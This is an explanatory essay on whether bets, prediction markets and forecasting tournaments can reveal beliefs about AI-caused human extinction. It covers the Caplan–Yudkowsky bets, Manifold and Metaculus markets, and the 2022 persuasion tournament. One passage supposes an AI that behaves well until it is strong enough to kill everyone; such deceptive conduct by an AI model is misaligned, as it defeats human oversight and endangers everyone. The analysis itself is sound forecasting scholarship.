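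None of the three debts is due yet. As of December 2026, Colbourn has about a year left to pay Grilo, and Caplan's two borrowers have just over three years. Real yields on US government bonds have stayed well below 5.5% since 2017, so Caplan is on course to earn more than he would have from those bonds if Yudkowsky pays.

The 2017 terms are nearly ten years old, but the two men could update the measurement by each naming a price at which he would cancel the debt. At a discount rate of 3%, a certain payment of $200 in three years is worth about $183 today (all sums are in 2017 dollars). If Yudkowsky thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving until 2030, he should pay no more than about $91 to be free of the debt. If Caplan trusts Yudkowsky to pay and sees no danger, he should refuse anything much below $183. The gap between the two prices would show how much they still disagree.

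### A bet that a boom or a disaster can win

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but isn't sure whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that allows for either outcome. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The payments rise with consumer prices, and neither man pays in advance.

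Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to reach four times its 2024 level by 2044. At a more ordinary 3%, it would reach only 1.8 times that level. If growth jumped to 30%, as in the models of transformative AI, the boom could start as late as 2041 and Karnofsky would still win the bet. He believes his side would have lost over every previous twenty-year period in history.

Caplan judges the bet and has agreed to count strange kinds of production that official statistics might leave out, such as goods that autonomous AI systems make in outer space for their own purposes. The disaster doesn't need to involve AI, so Karnofsky would also win if a war halved the world's output.

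This bet involves no loan. Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so he should expect to gain if he puts the chance of a boom or a disaster above one in six, or 17%. The timing also favours him, because Caplan must pay within three months of a clear win for Karnofsky, while Karnofsky can't lose until the end of 2044. If the change came after ten years and he discounted at 5%, the threshold would fall to about 11%.

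But a dollar won't be worth the same in each outcome. Suppose that σ is 1 and that Karnofsky's spending rises and falls with the world's output. If output quadruples, $5,000 would be worth only as much to him as $1,250 is now. If output halves, it would be worth as much as $10,000. Losing $1,000 in an ordinary 2044 would hurt about as much as losing $550 today. His break-even probability is therefore about 31% if he expects to win only through a boom, and about 5% if he expects to win only through a disaster. Nobody can convert the odds into a single probability without knowing how likely he thinks each of the two is relative to the other.

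Karnofsky's odds in his bet with Caplan depend only on what he expects if both men live to see the result. Extinction would meet his winning condition, since output would fall by more than half, but the stakes are void if either man dies before the bet is settled. The probability he gives to extinction therefore has no effect on whether he should accept.

That is also why Karnofsky didn't need the money in advance. Both men expect to be able to settle after a boom, and probably after most disasters that leave half the economy intact. World output has grown by only a few percent a year since 2024, so neither threshold is close. The bet has eighteen years left.

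## Whether taking or refusing a doom bet reveals a belief

Few people who fear extinction from AI have made a bet like Yudkowsky's or Colbourn's, and two economists think this casts doubt on how seriously they take the danger. Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. If they took their view seriously, he added, "they obviously would so borrow."

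Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect AI to cause human extinction should bet against the stock market. In his Marginal Revolution post *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he listed ten excuses he had heard from people in the effective altruism movement for not doing so, including not knowing when the world will end and not needing money if it does. He called all ten "first-order wrong".

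Cowen was more specific in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), where he suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keeping the rest of one's money invested. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it pays off if the market falls below that price. Cowen meant options whose fixed price is far below today's market price, which are cheap because they pay only in a crash. He suspects that the worriers don't buy them because, deep down, they sense that AI won't be so bad.

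The argument assumes that people who expect extinction would be better off, by their own standards, making one of these trades, and that people who would be better off trading usually do so. Chow and colleagues rely only on the first assumption, because they present their advice to borrow as an opportunity and not as a test of sincerity.

### Betting on a crash

The science writer Tom Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. He argued that betting against shares would lose money in a boom and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied in a 2026 post that many of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when the bet would pay out while there was still time to use the money. So they disagree about how likely shares are to crash well before everyone dies.

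Suppose $5,000 buys options that pay $100,000 if the market halves within a year. An investor sees a 30% chance of extinction within ten years, or about 3.5% a year, and thinks there is a 50% chance that extinction would begin with such a crash. Ignoring ordinary crashes, her expected payout is about $1,750, so she should buy the options only if a dollar would be worth nearly three times as much to her in the crash. If $5,000 bought five times as much protection, she should buy it even if a dollar would be worth no more to her then. Cowen says that if markets price such risks badly, people have all the more reason to buy, but he doesn't give a price.

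In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the columnist Yglesias (2026) replied that most investment advice he hears from people worried about AI safety is optimistic. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, and some recommend options that pay off if the whole market soars. They believe that AI will advance very fast and that this might kill everyone, and for an investor the first belief matters more. On this view, the people who should bet against the market are those who think AI is a bubble.

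Cowen considers purchases of shares like Nvidia "easy bets", because buyers who are wrong about AI will still earn a normal return. He is right that owning Nvidia doesn't show a fear of extinction. But someone who expects share prices to rise until extinction has no reason to buy the put options he proposes, however frightened they are.

### A pessimist with savings

If the sceptic pays first, the bet doesn't depend on a crash, because the pessimist gets the money immediately. But the money helps her only if she spends it, and she must still be able to repay. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* claimed that such a bet "can't possibly be good for you" unless you plan to spend all your money before the debt falls due.

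Suppose a pessimist has $10,000 in savings and no other income, and thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will be dead by a certain date. A sceptic offers her $1,000 now if she will pay back $2,000 on that date. Suppose also that there is no interest, that σ is 1, and that she divides her money between the years before the date and an equally long period after it.

If she refuses, her best plan is to spend $5,882 before the date and keep $4,118 for afterwards. If she accepts, she has $11,000 but owes $2,000, which leaves $9,000, and her best plan is to spend $5,294 before the date and $3,706 after it. She would therefore spend $588 less before the date if she accepted, even though the bet was supposed to let her enjoy the time she has left.

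The bet wouldn't help her even if she thought extinction more likely. If she put the chance at 90%, she would spend $9,091 before the date without the bet and $8,182 with it. She can always spend $1,000 of her own savings instead. That would leave her $1,000 poorer if the world survives, while spending the $1,000 from the bet would leave her $2,000 poorer. The bet would help her only if she spent all $11,000 and defaulted.

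This makes the break-even probabilities for the actual bets less reliable. They rest on the assumption that, apart from ordinary discounting, a dollar is worth as much to the pessimist now as it would be after the date if she survived. That is reasonable if she hasn't changed her spending. But if she is already spending more because she is afraid, an extra dollar is worth less to her now and she has less left for later, so the sceptic's offer is just an expensive loan to her.

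### A pessimist without savings

The commenter's claim is too strong for someone who can't borrow against future earnings. Suppose the pessimist will spend her $10,000 before the date and live on $10,000 of wages after it, and can't borrow against those wages. If she accepts the $1,000, she can spend $11,000 before the date and $8,000 after it.

Counting only dollars, she should accept if she thinks extinction is more than 50% likely. But going from $10,000 to $8,000 hurts more than twice as much as going from $10,000 to $11,000 helps, so she should accept only above 57%. Larger bets at the same odds require a stronger belief:

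| She receives now | She owes later | Lowest probability of extinction at which she should accept |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | 50% |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 57% |
| $3,000 | $6,000 | 71% |
| $4,500 | $9,000 | 84% |

One of Caplan's readers couldn't understand why the pessimists weren't betting him much more money, and the table gives one reason.

If she puts the chance of extinction at 30%, she should refuse to take $1,000 now and repay $2,000 later, but she should agree to repay up to $1,273. A sceptic who was sure of being repaid and could otherwise earn 2% a year would need only about $1,075 after 3.67 years, the length of Grilo's bet with Colbourn. So the two could bet, but not on terms that doubled the sceptic's money. If she turns down the $2,000 bet, the sceptic learns only that she puts the chance at no more than 57%, so she may still think extinction quite likely.

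### Bank loans and the risk of default

A debt that doubles in 3.7 years costs about 21% a year above inflation, or 24% in nominal terms if inflation is 3%. A pessimist whose bank charges less than that should borrow from the bank instead of betting, since she won't have to repay either lender if humanity dies out. Grilo's conclusion supports Caplan. He argued that anyone who refuses a bet because banks offer better terms should probably borrow more from the bank, and should turn to bets once the bank's terms become as bad as theirs.

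Borrowing from a bank is sound advice for someone who fears extinction, until the debt becomes too big to repay comfortably. But bank borrowing is much harder for outsiders to see than a bet. If she pays off a student loan as slowly as possible or buys a car on credit, nobody will know that she has acted on her belief, including Caplan, who can observe only who accepts his bets.

The sceptic risks not being repaid. One commenter on Grilo's bet with Colbourn argued that someone who expected the end within four years would be irrational to have any money left at the deadline, so nobody should lend to him in good faith. Colbourn replied that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", so he had to plan for survival too. He added that he would want to repay even at 90%, because people grabbing short-term gains at everyone else's expense had created the danger.

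The people most convinced of extinction are the riskiest to lend to. A sceptic who sees a 20% chance of default values a promise of $2,000 at no more than a guaranteed $1,600. He will therefore ask for a larger repayment, and the odds will exaggerate how much the two disagree about extinction. They may not disagree at all, since someone with high-interest credit card debt could accept the terms while certain that humanity will survive.

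### Whether believers change how they live

Caplan's point about borrowing is part of a wider suspicion that people who predict doom live as if they didn't believe it. *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, repeats a story from the psychologist Paul Bloom. A computer scientist told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the scientist avoided the question.

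How suspicious this is depends on the probability. The pessimist in the example, who lives on her savings, would keep 50% of them for after the date if she saw no danger. She should keep 47% if she puts the probability of extinction at 10%, 41% at 30%, 9% at 90% and 1% at 99%. Someone who claims to be 99% sure of extinction but has an ordinary pension plan is therefore departing a long way from what the theory recommends. At 10%, she could save almost normally, and nobody could tell from her savings that she was worried.

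Even sincere believers may not do what the theory recommends. The LessWrong post cites research showing that people who learn they are dying change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. Some may be saving money for their heirs, which would be pointless before an extinction. But if a fatal diagnosis changes spending so little, an unchanged pension is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe a forecast of extinction.

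The post's main explanation is social. People who expect a normal future can follow a standard plan of a degree, a house and a pension, but society offers no such plan to those who don't. People trying to persuade officials to take AI seriously also have to look sensible. A campaigner who had emptied her retirement account because she expected extinction would be acting on her belief, but few officials would listen to her.

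The post adds that many prominent pessimists act on their belief by devoting their time and money to preventing the catastrophe. That is probably better evidence than a $100 bet, since a career is a much larger commitment, but it is also imperfect because the work may bring income and status.

### What a public bet adds

Forecasts of doom are often vague about when it will come and what would count as doom. Anyone who signs a bet has to specify both, and risks losing money and some reputation. Caplan hoped that his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky would also "advance our knowledge". If Bloom's computer scientist had signed such a bet, he would have had to replace "ten years or so" with a specific date.

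Publicity also gives people a reason to accept bad terms, and it was Colbourn's main motive. At a discount rate of 5%, he needed to put the probability of extinction at 40% to gain from Grilo's terms, or at only 28% if the attention was worth €2,000 to him. One commenter objected to people presenting bets as statements of belief when they expected to lose money and make up for it in publicity. The commenter gave Balaji Srinivasan's failed 2023 bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days as another example. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money.

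A more serious problem is that people can only ever see the optimist win. If Caplan collects from Yudkowsky and Colbourn in January 2030, the result will be public, but if either of them is right, no one will be alive to record it. Suppose sceptics made twenty consecutive bets of this kind, each covering a period with a 5% chance of extinction. Humanity would have only about a 36% chance of surviving all twenty periods, but any survivors would see that the sceptics had won every bet.

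Those wins would still be some evidence for the sceptic's view. Surviving twenty times in a row is certain if there is no danger and 36% likely if the danger is 5% each time, so it favours that view by a factor of about 2.8. In most other kinds of betting, twenty straight wins would be overwhelming evidence that the winner knew better.

Bets on AI's economic effects don't have this problem. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. His side breaks even if the probability of that is 20%. Either side could be alive to collect its winnings. But a win for MacAskill's side would show only that AI had become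 extremely powerful, and as Yglesias points out, the greatest optimists and the people worried about safety already agree on that.

### Reading an acceptance, a refusal and the odds

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that someone who warns of extinction really believes it. You expect only 10% of sincere believers to accept a doom bet, because most of them have savings, can borrow more cheaply elsewhere or don't want to look eccentric. You also expect 2% of insincere people to accept, for publicity or because they are short of cash. If this person accepts, the chance that they are sincere rises to 83%. If they refuse, it falls only to 48%.

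Refusing a doom bet is stronger evidence of doubt when other reasons for refusing can be ruled out. Suppose someone says that extinction within four years is 90% likely, has no savings, expects a steady salary and can't get a bank loan. If they turn down $1,000 now in return for repaying $2,000 later, their refusal is hard to reconcile with their stated belief. Cowen and Caplan address their challenge to a much larger group, and most of its members could refuse for reasons other than doubt.

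The agreed odds reveal least about the probability either person has in mind. A repayment of twice the stake might reflect a strong belief in extinction, but it might also reflect the pessimist's shortage of cash or the sceptic's doubts about being repaid. It would help to ask each of them privately for the worst terms they would have accepted. The pessimist in the example would say $1,273, and someone who knew her savings, her wages and what her bank would lend could calculate from that figure that she thought extinction was 30% likely.

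## Prediction markets and forecasting contests on extinction

The terms of a private bet depend on two people's savings, credit and wish for publicity. A prediction market reduces the influence of any one person's circumstances by letting thousands of people trade, and it produces a new price every day. But Caplan and Grilo could pay the pessimists in advance, whereas a prediction market pays the winners only after the event.

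### A contract that can never pay

Most platforms issue contracts in pairs. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't, so the two prices should add up to $1. In a market on human extinction, a "yes" share should cost nothing, however likely traders think extinction is, because nobody would be alive to spend the payout.

In practice, the market may have no price, because the platform can't issue a pair of "yes" and "no" contracts unless somebody pays for each. An optimist might offer 99 cents for "no", but nobody has a reason to pay the remaining cent for "yes".

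The wording of a question can leave a loophole. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a market on whether humans will be extinct before 2030. The market counts only biological humans, so a user pointed out that if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then, the "yes" bettors would win and could still collect.

### Money tied up for years

Prices on distant events are unreliable even when the winners will be alive to collect. If savings earn 5% a year, a certain $1 in ten years is worth $1 / 1.05¹⁰, or about 61 cents, today. If the platform pays no interest, someone sure an event will happen should therefore pay at most 61 cents for a ten-year "yes" share, and someone sure it won't should pay at most 61 cents for "no", which corresponds to a "yes" price of 39 cents. Every ten-year contract should then trade between 39 and 61 cents, whatever people believe.

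Most of these contracts wouldn't trade, because two people can both expect to gain from a deal only if their probability estimates are at least 63 percentage points apart, for example 85% and 20%.

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found the same kind of distortion in more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 real markets. Prices were fairly accurate when an event was close. For events further away, prices were biased towards 50%, with likely outcomes priced too low and unlikely ones too high. The bias was much smaller than the simple calculation predicts, partly because traders can sell before the event.

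The two largest real-money platforms now pay interest to reduce the problem, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. Kalshi's help page lists 3.5% on cash and open positions, and Polymarket's *What are we doing* lists 4% on selected markets, paid "to keep long-term pricing accurate".

Few long markets have settled since then, so Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets*, tested the idea on simulated traders run by language models, where the true probability of each event was known and could be compared with the price. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, but it cut the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 75% to 17%. Paying interest raised that share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Language models may trade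 more rationally than people, and two years is short compared with the wait on most extinction questions.

Paying interest on stakes doesn't make a prediction market reveal beliefs about extinction, because the displayed chance still depends on interest rates and not on how likely traders think extinction is. Suppose the platform itself sells both sides, so that optimists can buy "no" without finding a pessimist. If savings earn 5% and the platform pays no interest, optimists stop buying when a ten-year "no" share costs 61 cents, and the platform displays a 39% chance of extinction. If the platform pays 4%, they keep buying until "no" costs about 91 cents, and the displayed chance is 9%. If it pays 5%, the displayed chance falls to zero.

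### What the questions show

Halperin looked for long-term, real-money markets on advanced AI and found almost none. The extinction questions with many participants are on Manifold and Metaculus. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, which they can't exchange for cash. Metaculus, which isn't a market, awards points for accurate forecasts.

The early 2025 figures in the table come from *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on LessWrong. The June 2026 price is from Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page, which lists the markets he created. The other figures come from the Metaculus questions *Will humans go extinct before 2100*, which the user jzima opened in 2017, and *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct*, which will_aldred opened in 2024.

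| Question | Platform | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Martin Randall's market) | Manifold | 5% | Early 2025 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Yudkowsky's market) | Manifold | 13% | Early 2025 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 or 2150 (separate markets) | Manifold | 12% to 13% each | Early 2025 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold | 14% | June 2026 |
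| Humans extinct five years after AGI | Metaculus | 7%, then 2% | Early 2025, October 2025 |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people before 2100 | Metaculus | 2% | Early 2025 and October 2025 |
| Humans extinct before 2100 from any cause | Metaculus | 1% | October 2025 |

Some of these forecasts conflict. In early 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of extinction within five years of AGI at 7%, but the chance that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people this century at 2%. Different people answer each question, and nobody can profit from pointing out the conflict.

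The Manifold prices barely change between 2060 and 2150. Taken literally, they imply that AI would pose almost no danger in those ninety years. The post gives this interpretation, but it also notes that traders have little reason to bet on questions that won't settle for decades. This lack of incentive is the more plausible explanation, because traders who don't work out how the risk differs between 2060 and 2150 will copy the price of one market into the next.

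Yudkowsky designed his market so that "yes" bettors could profit. The question is about 2030, but the market closes in 2027, when Manifold will cancel the remaining bets and return the mana. Someone who buys "yes" at 13% and sells at 20% keeps the gain. But someone who buys on the last day gets her mana back whatever she paid, so she has no reason to prefer one price over another. The price is then a forecast of other traders' mood. The market also probably attracts people who share Yudkowsky's views, which could explain part of the gap between 13% and 5%.

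### Play money, loans and points

Manifold's users can't lose real money, so they risk little by betting "yes" on extinction to state an opinion. The site's loans also reduced the mana tied up in such a bet. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes how the site lent users 1% of the mana still locked in a bet each day, free of interest. A bettor got back 63% of her stake after 100 days and 97% after a year. She had to repay only when the market settled, so she would never repay if she was right about extinction.

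Loans only partly compensate bettors for waiting. The post gives the example of someone who values mana 1% less for each day of delay and bets 100 mana on a fair coin that will be tossed in a week. The bet costs her 6.8 mana in today's terms without a loan and 6.6 with one. Interest of 1% a day would cut the cost to 0.07 mana.

Manifold tried paying interest at 5% a year. It soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the payments, according to its *New financial system* (2026). It kept the free loans but capped them, which again makes distant questions less attractive.

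Metaculus's scoring gives forecasters an incentive to understate the risk of extinction. A forecaster who believes there is a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 will care about her score only if humanity survives, and in that case a lower forecast always scores better. A commenter quoted in *Some Global Catastrophic Risk Estimates* recommends the lowest possible number as the "optimal strategy", while admitting to be half joking. But the same Metaculus question has stood at 0.3% and 1.4% at other times, so at least some users are probably trying to answer honestly.

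A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls Manifold's extinction markets "mana-weighted polls", which is a fair description. The weights matter because, according to *Manifold Markets Isn't Very Good*, a few users with a lot of mana can hold these prices wherever they like. In an ordinary market, other traders would win those users' money when the market settled.

### Betting on warning signs

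Bettors can avoid the problem by betting on smaller disasters, which leave people alive to collect. The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, set up a series of markets on whether an AI disaster will kill at least 1,000 people, 10,000 people and so on before 2029. In wars and epidemics, the chance of a disaster often shrinks by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold rise in deaths, a pattern called a power law. If AI disasters follow this pattern, forecasters can use the markets on lower death tolls to estimate the probability of the highest.

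Suppose the markets give a 20% chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 10% chance of at least 100,000. The death of all 8 billion people is nearly five tenfold steps beyond 100,000 deaths, so if the probability keeps halving at each step, the chance of extinction is about 0.33%. Lowering the second market's price from 10% to 8% would reduce the estimate to 0.09%, a drop of almost three-quarters.

Actual prices were much less precise than that. In early 2025 the ladder gave a 55% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 56% chance of at least 10,000, although the higher toll can't be more likely than the lower one. Fewer than 15 people had traded in either market. A more serious problem is that the people most worried about AI don't expect AI disasters to follow the curve. They fear a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to kill everyone, in which case there may be no smaller disasters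 to bet on.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and Near Misses* describes a problem with betting on rare disasters, even ones that people survive. Traders who overestimate the danger lose a little money every year and eventually stop trading, while those who underestimate it lose only when the disaster happens. If the true risk is 2% a year, a trader who treats it as zero has a 67% chance of going twenty years without a loss and looking like a good forecaster throughout.

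The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different kind of warning in *Refuge Markets*. People would trade tickets to a shelter stocked to survive a catastrophe, and the ticket price would rise with the danger. A follow-up post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, compares this price with the price of a similar resort stay, to remove the value of the room. If a month in the refuge costs $10 more than a month in the resort, and the buyer would pay $1 million to survive a catastrophe, she is acting as if the chance of needing the refuge that month is about 1 in 100,000. Hanson thinks buyers only need to expect a good chance that the operators will honour the tickets. The method might work for a pandemic or a nuclear war. But an AI that could kill everyone outside the shelter could probably also reach the people inside, so the ticket would be as worthless as a "yes" share.

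### Conditional markets

A conditional market cancels all bets unless some condition holds. In Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, 22 traders had put a 46% chance on Yudkowsky then admitting that he was wrong. The market is void if everyone dies, but bettors can collect in every other case, so the price can be informative, but only about worlds in which humanity survives.

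Many ordinary markets contain the same condition without stating it. In an example from *Prediction Markets Have an Anthropic Bias to Deal With*, a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1, a 33% chance of paying nothing and a 17% chance of returning the buyer's money. The fair price p satisfies

p = 0.5 + p/6,

which gives 60 cents. If humanity dies out in the remaining 17% of cases, the traders don't care about their losses in those cases, so the price is again 60 cents for an event that is only 50% likely. In principle, one could calculate the risk of extinction from the gap. But that requires knowing the 50% from some other source, and nobody does.

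Other conditional questions cover how dangerous AI would be under different circumstances. In early 2025, Metaculus users put existential risk at 50% if general AI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 29% if it arrived in the 2030s, 12% if it arrived between 2040 and 2060, and 8% if it arrived later. These forecasts alone do not show that delaying AI by twenty years would remove most of the danger.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because a condition can be a sign of something else that affects the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues made this argument against using conditional markets to choose policies, and *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with mask mandates. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a mandate, a severe one kills 10,000 people and a mild one 1,000. A mandate would cut deaths by a fifth in either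 case, and the government imposes one in 80% of severe epidemics and 20% of mild ones. Traders who know this will forecast 6,560 deaths if there is a mandate and 2,800 if there isn't. Both forecasts are correct, but someone comparing them could wrongly conclude that mandates more than double the number of deaths.

The Metaculus answers may work the same way. AI might arrive by 2030 only if it is easy to build, in which case many careless groups could build it. It might arrive in 2070 only if governments had spent decades controlling it. Forcing a delay would change the date, but it would not necessarily make AI harder to build or governments more careful. A market on extinction after an international pause could also mislead, since governments would be most likely to agree to a pause after something had frightened them.

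If a lottery decided the policy, the choice would not be evidence about the danger. A government could use a lottery to decide which towns get a minor rule, but not to decide on a worldwide pause on AI.

### Settling on somebody else's answer

A market can settle without waiting for extinction if it pays out based on an opinion. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. The simplest version pays traders according to the market's own later price.

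Researchers once ran markets on which scientific findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments, and the prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. Some of the experiments took so long that the researchers settled those markets at their own final prices. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, points out that this doesn't show that such markets work, since the traders had expected real results to settle their bets. When everyone knows that a market will settle at its own price, that price is like a bubble, with no underlying value. If everyone expects the market to close at 3%, then 3% is the right bid, and the same is true of 30%.

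Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a better version. People report probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report the market ends with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. All but a few of the participants are then paid by how close they came to the final report f. Someone who reported p scores

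f × ln(p) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − p).

The score is always negative, and it is highest when a forecaster's report, p, equals the final report, f. If the final report is 10%, a forecaster who said 10% scores −0.33, one who said 30% scores −0.44 and one who said 1% scores −0.47. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports as well as her own evidence, so her answer should be a reasonable substitute for the truth. Each forecaster therefore does best by reporting what the evidence so far suggests.

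This works only if the last person answers honestly and everyone else expects her to. That is a reasonable hope for a factual question on which each person holds some private evidence. With extinction, participants have mostly read the same arguments and disagree about how to interpret them. If they all expect the final report to be 1% because that number sounds sensible, everyone who says 1% is paid well and the market reveals nothing about what they believe.

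Manifold has several markets that settle on other people's judgements. *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* will settle on the probability of an AI catastrophe that experts in 2100 think people should have given in 2023, and 17 traders had put it at 38%. *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* uses a similar panel and had three traders. Experts may understand the danger better in 2100, but each panel will meet only if humanity has survived, and its members may find it hard to believe that a disaster that never happened had been likely.

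A quicker version on Manifold (2024) settles based on the next large survey of AI researchers. The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023 on the survey's general question. A question about humans losing control of AI produced a median of 10%. Traders therefore have to predict how the organisers will word the question as well as what researchers believe.

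### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring also pays people for predicting opinions, but it uses two separate groups. Each group forecasts the other's median estimate and earns more the closer it comes. The groups can't talk to each other, so if each expects the other to work hard and reason well, the obvious strategy is to estimate the true answer as accurately as possible.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to be scored either on how well they matched other people's forecasts (reciprocal scoring) or on how well they predicted the real outcome. All the questions had answers that later became known. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. So people can forecast well when they are paid only for matching others, at least on questions similar to ones they have practised on.

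Extinction is a harder case for this method. Suppose a forecaster has studied AI closely and believes the risk is 20%, but expects the other group to say 1%. She earns most by answering 1%, so her forecast leaves out what she knows. That is harmless if the other group has considered the same evidence and rejected it, but if it hasn't looked at that evidence, both groups will agree on an estimate that may be wrong.

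Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary scoring because forecasts of catastrophes get so little feedback. They would also use it to judge which explanations are insightful and which policies would most reduce the risk.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to apply these ideas was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-term political and economic questions) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

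The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, the teams read each other's arguments. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring and asked participants both to state their own beliefs and to predict what the others would say.

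| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer.

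Bias in both groups could explain why experts estimate a higher risk than superforecasters. Experts may exaggerate the risk because people who are worried about AI are more likely to become experts on it. Superforecasters may underestimate it because they made their reputations on questions where the safest guess is that little will change. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* cites an account by Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, to support a suspicion that people with very low estimates don't understand why AI is hard to align, but concedes that the suspicion may be biased.

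The participants gave their final answers a month before ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had an answer, including several on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
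| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate change, nuclear weapons and disease.

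If you had trusted the two groups equally, you would have put the risk of extinction at 1.7%, the average of their estimates. On the AI questions, the experts gave the three actual results between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives 17, but that counts the surprising speed of AI progress three times. If you now trust the experts three times as much as the superforecasters, your estimate rises to 2.3%. Even trusting the experts completely would raise it to only 3%.

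The experts might want to raise their figure as well, since AI reached these scores sooner than they thought likely. But they can't work out from the scores how much to raise it, because someone could have predicted every score correctly and still be wrong about whether a very capable AI would kill people.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its fifth wave, published in February 2026, asked superforecasters when AI would become better at forecasting than they are. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the institute's short summary left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. Asking the same people repeatedly lets researchers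 see who was right about the speed of AI progress, and whether they change their minds about AI's dangers as it improves.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Identifying good short-term forecasters from their records takes a long time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that about 100 questions are needed to distinguish skill from luck. It describes a shortcut called proxy scoring, which rates people immediately by how close their forecasts are to a good group's consensus. On extinction questions, proxy scoring would give a lower score to anyone who disagreed with the group, and no later result could correct it.

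A record of disasters that didn't happen is weak evidence, as is a run of doom bets won by sceptics. Suppose one forecaster gave each of 38 unrelated, survivable disasters a 0.38% chance, another gave each a 3% chance, and none happened. That would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 2.8. After 100 such questions the factor would be about 14, but extinction is a single question.

Without a score, the 3% and the 0.38% are the considered opinions of two groups of careful people. Reciprocal scoring measures what each group expects careful people to think, and a Manifold price measures how much mana people will spend to move a number. These figures may still help track changes in opinion. For example, *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* suggests watching whether the estimates fall when governments sign a treaty. That works only if the same kinds of people keep answering under the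 same rules, and Manifold changed its loan rules twice in January 2026.
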